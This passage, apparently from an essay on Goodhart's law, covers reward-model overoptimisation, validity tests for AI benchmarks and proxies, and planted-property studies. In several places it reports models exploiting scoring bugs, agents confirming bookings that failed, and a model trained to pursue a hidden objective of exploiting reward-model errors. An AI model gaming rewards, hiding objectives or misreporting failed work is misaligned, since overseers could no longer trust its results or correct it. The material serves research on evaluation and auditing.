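The idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a remark to that effect about monetary policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study selection on ever higher proxy values and distinguish three ways in which it can go wrong:

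- *Benign:* the correlation between proxy and target disappears among the selected candidates, but the target still rises to its maximum.
- *Weak:* the target stays below some limit short of its maximum.
- *Strong:* the target falls to its minimum.

The first table column without a bug shows a benign case. Score and target correlate at 0.71 across all candidates, but only at about 0.23 among those that score above 5. The scores in that group are close together, so they are a poor guide to which candidate is best, even though the group is far better than average. A developer who saw only the top candidates could wrongly conclude that the score had stopped working.

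Earlier studies had assumed that the error is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If target and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the expected target at a high proxy value *m* is about

$\dfrac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 0.8. It falls to 0.71 if *c* is 1 and rises to 1 if *c* is −1. Negative dependence raises the fraction here because a candidate whose error lowers its score needs a higher target value to reach the same score.

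Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so selecting for a higher score selects for a lower target. In that case, the proxy and target are also negatively correlated across all candidates, so a developer with a few measurements of the target could notice the problem in advance.

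Heavy-tailed errors can reduce the expected target of high-scoring candidates more when the errors depend on the target. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the target is never negative and averages 1, and candidates with a low target are the most likely to have a huge error. In one version, the expected target among candidates that score above *m* is about 1/*m*², or about 0.01 when *m* is 10. If the error were independent, the expected target would stay close to 1. They found that a lighter tail made the target fall faster, because a huge error was then even stronger evidence of a low target.

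This is one constructed example, and they do not claim that real errors follow it. But cheating could plausibly produce the same pattern. If a model exploits bugs mainly on tasks it cannot solve, as may have happened in METR's tests, the least capable runs will have the most inflated scores.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants by the way the link between proxy and target breaks.

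| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for error | The winner of 1,000 candidates scores 4.58 but has an expected target of 2.29 |
| Extremal | Proxy and target are related differently at extreme values than in the range where researchers observed them | Longer answers are more helpful up to a page, then less |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy by a route that does not improve the target | Training on a test's format raises the score without adding ability |
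| Adversarial | Other people or systems exploit the proxy for their own ends | A supplier tunes a model to a public leaderboard to win customers |

Real cases often combine several variants. The heart drugs are a causal failure because having few extra beats is associated with a lower death rate, but suppressing the beats did not lower it. The scoring bug is partly regressional, because selection favours the error, and partly extremal, because the error appears only at scores that candidates never reach without exploiting it.

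The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can correct a purely regressional error by halving the winner's score, as the formula implies, without changing the winner. Shrinking the heart drugs' improvement on the surrogate by any amount would not have revealed that they increased deaths.

### Optimising against a reward model

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Collecting human judgements throughout would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models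 against these smaller models.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. When Gao and colleagues sampled *n* answers and kept the one the small reward model liked best, the gain in gold score followed the curve

$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$

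where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the decline sets in. For reinforcement learning, they fitted $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger reward models could take more optimisation before the gold score suffered.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first curve peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d*, its square root, is only about 2.4 even with 1,000 answers.

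With regressional error and normal distributions, the expected target still rises with the proxy, though more slowly. The decline must therefore have another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors or a relationship that reverses at extreme values.

The 2022 experiments used older models, but judges still reward answers for how they read. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models acting as customer-service agents in a simulation. A run succeeds only if the simulated database ends in the correct state. If an agent politely confirms a booking that failed, a judge that reads only the transcript may pass the run.

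A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed 17.3% of the failed runs. Quinn and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rubric to better match the true outcomes of a small set of runs, which lowered the rate on new runs to 11.5%. The difference comes from three runs, and one model with 7 billion weights was both agent and judge, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The two judges did not differ significantly in their overall agreement with the true outcomes.

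A false-pass rate of 17.3% matters more on hard tasks. Suppose the judge also passes 90% of successful runs. If an agent succeeds half the time, about 84% of the runs that pass are real successes. If it succeeds a tenth of the time, only about 37% are. Training on the runs that pass would then mostly reinforce failures that the judge passes. Optimisation could exploit this error, but Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent this way, so their result does not show what would happen if it did.

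### Whether improvements keep matching

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, proposes asking whether improvements in the surrogate and the target continue to *match* as optimisation proceeds, instead of whether the two are correlated. Its model is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When a heavier load slows the engine, weights on a spinning shaft drop and a valve admits more steam. This feedback matches the supply of steam to the demand.

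Correlations can mislead in a system with feedback. If a governor holds a steam engine's speed almost constant, the speed hardly correlates with either the load or the steam supply, although both affect it.

The invented reward curve shows the opposite mistake. Suppose a developer optimises from *d* = 0 to *d* = 7 and the proxy rises in proportion to *d*. The gold score climbs to 2.5 at *d* = 5, then drops to 2.1. Over the whole run, the proxy and gold score correlate at about 0.86 because most of the run comes before the peak. Each step after the peak raises the proxy and lowers the gold score, so a developer who checked that the two improved together would stop at *d* = 5. The proposal requires measuring the target during optimisation, which developers often use a proxy to avoid. The talk's abstract gives an argument but reports no experiments.

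In 2023 Yohan John and colleagues argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting on a proxy, not just in machine learning. Their examples include addiction, the peacock's tail, and bounties on dead rats, which gave people a reason to breed rats. In each case, they argue, something that benefits from the proxy comes under pressure to increase it by whatever means is easiest.

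This is plausible as a claim about risk, but it is so general that it is hard to test. Failed proxies support it, but working ones need not count against it, since they can be treated as not having failed yet. The mathematical effect of selecting on a proxy also depends on its errors, and the target can keep rising indefinitely when they are light-tailed. Some medical surrogates have also remained reliable despite heavy use. Fleming and DeMets regard blood pressure as apparently reliable for judging low-dose diuretics, because a trial confirmed that a programme based on those drugs improved survival and reduced heart attacks. They would not trust it for a new kind of blood-pressure drug, which might do harm through another mechanism.

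## How to test whether a proxy tracks its target

Doctors can check a surrogate against deaths, and developers can check a language-model judge against more trusted labels. But nobody can directly measure a model's reasoning ability or its tendency to deceive, so researchers have to test proxies for these indirectly. They can use four kinds of test, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

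| Test | What it needs | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare methods | Several properties, each measured in several ways | The scores depend on the property more than on the way of measuring it | A nuisance that all the methods share |
| Negative control | A case with the suspected nuisance but without the target | The nuisance alone does not produce the reading | Other nuisances, and a proxy that never responds to anything |
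| Change the proxy | A way to change the proxy and nothing else that affects the target | The proxy influences the target | Side effects of the change |
| Change the target | Models trained to have the property, ideally to different degrees | The proxy responds to the property | Properties that arise in some other way |

### Agreement between methods

Every test combines a trait with a method, as Campbell and Fiske argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). For example, a multiple-choice reasoning test measures both reasoning and skill with multiple-choice questions. To separate the two, a researcher must measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The table of correlations between these tests is called the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

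In an invented example, researchers test many language models on reasoning and knowledge. They test each ability once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that another language model scores. Suppose that every score is

$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{ability} + 0.7 \times \text{skill with the method} + \text{error}$

where abilities, skills and scores all have variance 1. The two abilities correlate at 0.4, and everything else is independent.

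| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.74) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.59 | (0.74) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.74) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | (0.74) |

The numbers in brackets are the correlations between two versions of the same test with different questions. The two versions share both the ability and the method, so they correlate at 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74. Two tests of the same ability by different methods share only the ability, so they correlate at 0.5² = 0.25. Tests of different abilities by the same method share the method, and the abilities themselves correlate at 0.4, so the tests correlate at 0.4 × 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.59.

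Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for such a table:

1. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should correlate more strongly than tests of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the researcher uses.

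The example meets the first two conditions, since 0.25 is above both 0 and 0.10, but fails the third, since 0.25 is well below 0.59. The fourth doesn't apply here because it needs at least three traits. Researchers who used only multiple-choice tests would see consistent scores and a correlation of 0.59, and would overestimate how strongly reasoning and knowledge are correlated. If they used both methods, they could divide 0.10 by 0.25 to recover the true correlation of 0.4.

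Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests rarely met all the conditions. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. When two methods disagree like this, one or both may be faulty, or the trait may not be a single thing.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical results, and grouped the rest by what they claim to measure. Model rankings on one reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety property, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often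 disagreed.

They then tested whether the scoring format explained these correlations, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers scored by a language model. A shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they grouped the formats into scoring by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer raised the correlation.

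The matrix can also show that a single benchmark is mislabelled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong when the passage does not say. A model that names the man may be biased or may reason poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

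Existing benchmarks do not combine every concept with every format, so this analysis separates concept from format less cleanly than the invented table does. It also does not control for general ability, which could raise correlations between any two capability benchmarks. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks does not necessarily mean they are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated properties.

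Statisticians have tried to estimate trait and method effects with formal models, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to converge on an answer and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. Even a perfect estimate would miss an unwanted influence that both methods share. If both reasoning tests use puzzles that are common on the web, models that remember the puzzles will do well on both, but not necessarily better on the knowledge tests. The matrix would then look more convincing, even though the two reasoning tests agree partly because both measure memory of the puzzles.

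### Negative controls

A researcher who suspects a nuisance like this can look for a case where the nuisance is present but the target is not. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes how epidemiologists do this. To detect bias in a study of whether a drug causes an illness, they choose a second outcome that the drug does not cause but that the same sources of bias affect. If the drug appears to cause the second outcome, they have reason to doubt the main result.

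One study of whether COVID-19 vaccines cause inflammation of the heart muscle used swimmer's ear, an infection of the ear canal, as its control. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* explains that no evidence links the vaccines to swimmer's ear, but that lockdowns and waves of infection could have affected both conditions. A rise in swimmer's ear after vaccination would therefore have suggested a cause other than the vaccine.

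The second condition is easy to overlook in machine learning. In the tests of sparse autoencoders, random networks often got high interpretability scores on ordinary text, but not on noise. Someone who tested random networks only on noise would have concluded that the scores were sound, because the noise also removed the regularities in the text that produced the high scores.

A proxy that always reads zero passes every negative control, so researchers also need a *positive control*, a case where the effect is known to exist. In *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection*, researchers checked whether their method could detect fatigue after infection in unvaccinated people, an effect earlier studies had established. As negative controls, they checked whether it wrongly found effects on ingrown toenails and accidental injuries, or differences between people who had a flu vaccine on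 odd-numbered days and those who had it on even-numbered days.

With many negative controls, a researcher can estimate how high a proxy tends to read when the target is absent. Bots and colleagues describe a method for doing this, which its inventors applied with 37 controls in one case and 67 in another. Suppose a language-model judge labels an average of 4% of answers as misaligned across 40 models with harmless training, and the standard deviation between models is 2 percentage points. A rate of 6% in a new model would then be unremarkable, but a rate of 12% would need an explanation.

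*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that a result near zero can come from two biases that cancel out. A control can also give a false alarm if it has a source of bias that the main comparison does not.

### Changing the proxy

Researchers sometimes treat a proxy as the reason a method works. They can test this by changing only the proxy and measuring whether the target changes too.

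Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a network's layers during training, became a standard method because it makes training faster and more stable. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and attributed its success to a reduction in *internal covariate shift*, the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Researchers widely accepted this explanation.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this by making the inputs unstable. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and, in some of them, added random noise after each batch normalisation layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every training step.

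| Network | Layer inputs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | Fairly stable | Slower |
| Batch normalisation | Fairly stable | Fast |
| Batch normalisation, then noise | Very unstable | Almost as fast |
| Noise without batch normalisation | Very unstable | Fails |

If batch normalisation worked by keeping the mean and variance of layer inputs stable, adding noise after the normalisation layers should have removed most of its benefit. But the noisy network trained better than a network without batch normalisation, even though its layer inputs were less stable than that network's. This is strong evidence against the original explanation that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift, at least when "shift" means a change in mean and variance.

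The same amount of noise stopped an ordinary network from training at all, so the experiment does not show that such shifts are harmless. It also leaves open whether batch normalisation helps networks to tolerate shifts rather than reducing them.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured shift under a broader definition. They calculated how a layer's weights should change, then updated all the earlier layers and calculated it again. A large difference would mean that the layer was learning from outdated information. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as networks without it, or more. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear units, there was almost no shift until they added batch normalisation. Batch normalisation therefore cannot owe its success to reducing this kind of shift, and they could conclude this by measuring the shift without manipulating it.

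Someone could still propose a third definition of internal covariate shift. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that the term has no precise formal definition, which makes it hard to falsify the claim that batch normalization works by reducing the shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that this does not seem to be a valid explanation.

Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. They support this with measurements and a mathematical analysis. They also found that several other kinds of normalisation smooth the loss and speed up training, even though they make layer inputs less stable than in an ordinary network. But they did not change the smoothness while keeping everything else fixed, so they have not given their own explanation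 the test that the original one failed.

Changing the proxy is the right test only if the proxy is supposed to affect its target. If the target is supposed to affect the proxy, as temperature affects a thermometer's reading, researchers have to change the target instead.

### Training models to have a known property

AI researchers can test a proxy by training a model to have a property and then checking whether the proxy detects it. This is close to setting the property to a chosen level, which psychologists cannot do with a person's intelligence when they check whether an IQ test responds to it.

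In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tried this with a tendency to protect living things. They trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about outcomes that benefit people, nature and the AI system itself. They trained the lightest version on these documents alone. For the middle version, they also gave extra weight to the words that matter most to a decision and added stories about repairing harm. For the heaviest version, they kept all of this and quadrupled the adapter rank, which let training change the model in more ways.

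They then asked each model to make decisions under six levels of pressure, from a neutral request up to and beyond a threat to shut the model down. At each level, 22 scenarios included an option that would do irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The main score is a weighted average of how often the model chose that option, so lower is better.

Northen and Wang tested whether two other measures could be used to tell how heavily a model had been trained. One was how much worse the model did when it could write freely before choosing than when it had to choose at once. The other compared the log-probabilities the model gave to a fixed protective answer and a fixed harmful one.

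| Model | Harmful choices out of 132 | Main score | Increase when writing freely | Preference for the protective answer, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 36 | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Lightest training | 1 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 2.09 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.027 | 0.178 | −0.11 |
| Heaviest training | 13 | 0.086 | 0.146 | 0.83 |

The main score clearly separates the trained models from the base model, but it orders the three trained models backwards. Someone who assumed that more training gives a better score would mistake the most lightly trained model for the most heavily trained one. To count as a measure of the amount of training, a candidate needed a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the true order. The correlation was 0.50 for the increase from writing freely, across the three trained models, and 0 for the preference measure, across all four models. The preference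 measure also did not reliably detect training, since the middle model scored slightly below the base.

Three trained models can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to dose would put them exactly backwards one time in six. Northen and Wang found the same backwards order when the models wrote freely and when a prompt encouraged harmful choices, but both tests used the same three models, each trained once. Training them again from new random seeds could produce a different order.

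The measurements also depend on the software. Updating the library that runs the model lowered the base model's score by 0.054, from 0.250 to 0.196, while the three trained models differ by only 0.082. At the highest pressure, the middle model made four harmful choices with its weights stored in 4 bits, but only one with 16 bits. Northen and Wang therefore compare the trained models only when all of them ran on the same software.

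The study also distinguishes the *dose* of training from the *depth* of the resulting disposition, meaning how well it holds up under pressure. On this view, the main score may be right, and heavier training may have produced a shallower disposition. The result would then be a reason not to infer depth from the amount of training, or the amount of training from behaviour. But depth is defined by behaviour under pressure, which the main score also measures, so the study has no independent check on whether the score measures depth correctly.

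"Dose" covers several different changes, because the step from light to middle changed the training data and emphasis, while the step from middle to heavy changed the adapter. The comparison was with an untrained model, not one trained for equally long on neutral text, so some of the improvement might come from further training in general.

Northen and Wang also tested whether a prompt could imitate the trained disposition. They told the models to talk about sustainability but decide according to short-term business results. The base model's score worsened from 0.250 to 0.973, while the lightest trained version's rose only to 0.068. They conclude that a prompt cannot imitate the disposition, but the experiment shows only that training made the models more resistant to a harmful prompt. Testing for imitation would require a prompt meant to make the untrained model choose well.

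### Searching for a hidden objective

A planted property can also test a whole investigation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that the training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than separate habits.

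Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three of them found the hidden objective, using methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

This is a more realistic test than asking whether a score differs between two known groups, because the teams did not know what to look for. But it used a single model, which had a hidden objective, so it cannot show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a model without one. The teams also combined several methods, so it is hard to judge any one method by their success.

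### Planted and natural properties

A proxy that detects planted properties may miss properties that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a property with a short period of narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues found that such training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that these changes reveal what the training was about. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed the traces. A proxy tested only on narrowly trained models might therefore detect traces of that training rather than the property itself.

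The CHIVE study gives another reason for concern, because tools that had helped with planted habits did not help predict unplanted behaviour. But finding a hidden habit is a different task from predicting how a change to a prompt will affect behaviour, so the difference in results may not be due to planting alone.

One reply is that planted properties are useful mainly for rejecting proxies. If planted properties are easier to detect than natural ones, a proxy that misses them is unlikely to do better in real use. This argument assumes that the planted property is at least as strong as the natural one, but a small amount of training might produce a weaker one.

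Researchers can also train the same property into several models by different methods, such as documents, rewards and example conversations, mixing in ordinary text each time. A proxy that responds to all of these models, but not to models trained equally long on something else, is less likely to be detecting traces of one training method.

A third option is to use natural behaviour whose cause researchers have established by experiment, such as the coding mistake that CHIVE traced to the names of a function's inputs. This avoids the objection, but works only for behaviour simple enough to trace to particular features of a prompt.

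### The cost of checking again

None of these tests shows that a proxy will work in every setting, and repeating them can take a lot of computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 AI chips to run their models and benchmarks. Their findings held for models released before and after October 2024, which suggests that researchers need not repeat all the tests with every new model. They also published the scores, so the developer of a new benchmark can run just that benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

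Planted-property tests are harder to reuse, because researchers have to train new models to test a proxy on a different base model. But the existing models remain useful for checking the measurement software. If their scores change after a software update, as the base model's did in Northen and Wang's study, the cause must be the software or chance, since the models are the same.

A new base model or training method needs more than this, because it can change how the proxy relates to the target, just as changing the images reversed the weight norm's correlation with plasticity. When a full test is impractical, a researcher can at least measure the target directly in a few cases from the new setting. This is easy for a language-model judge, which needs only a small sample of trusted labels. It is harder for plasticity, because researchers use a diagnostic to avoid the work of measuring plasticity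 directly.
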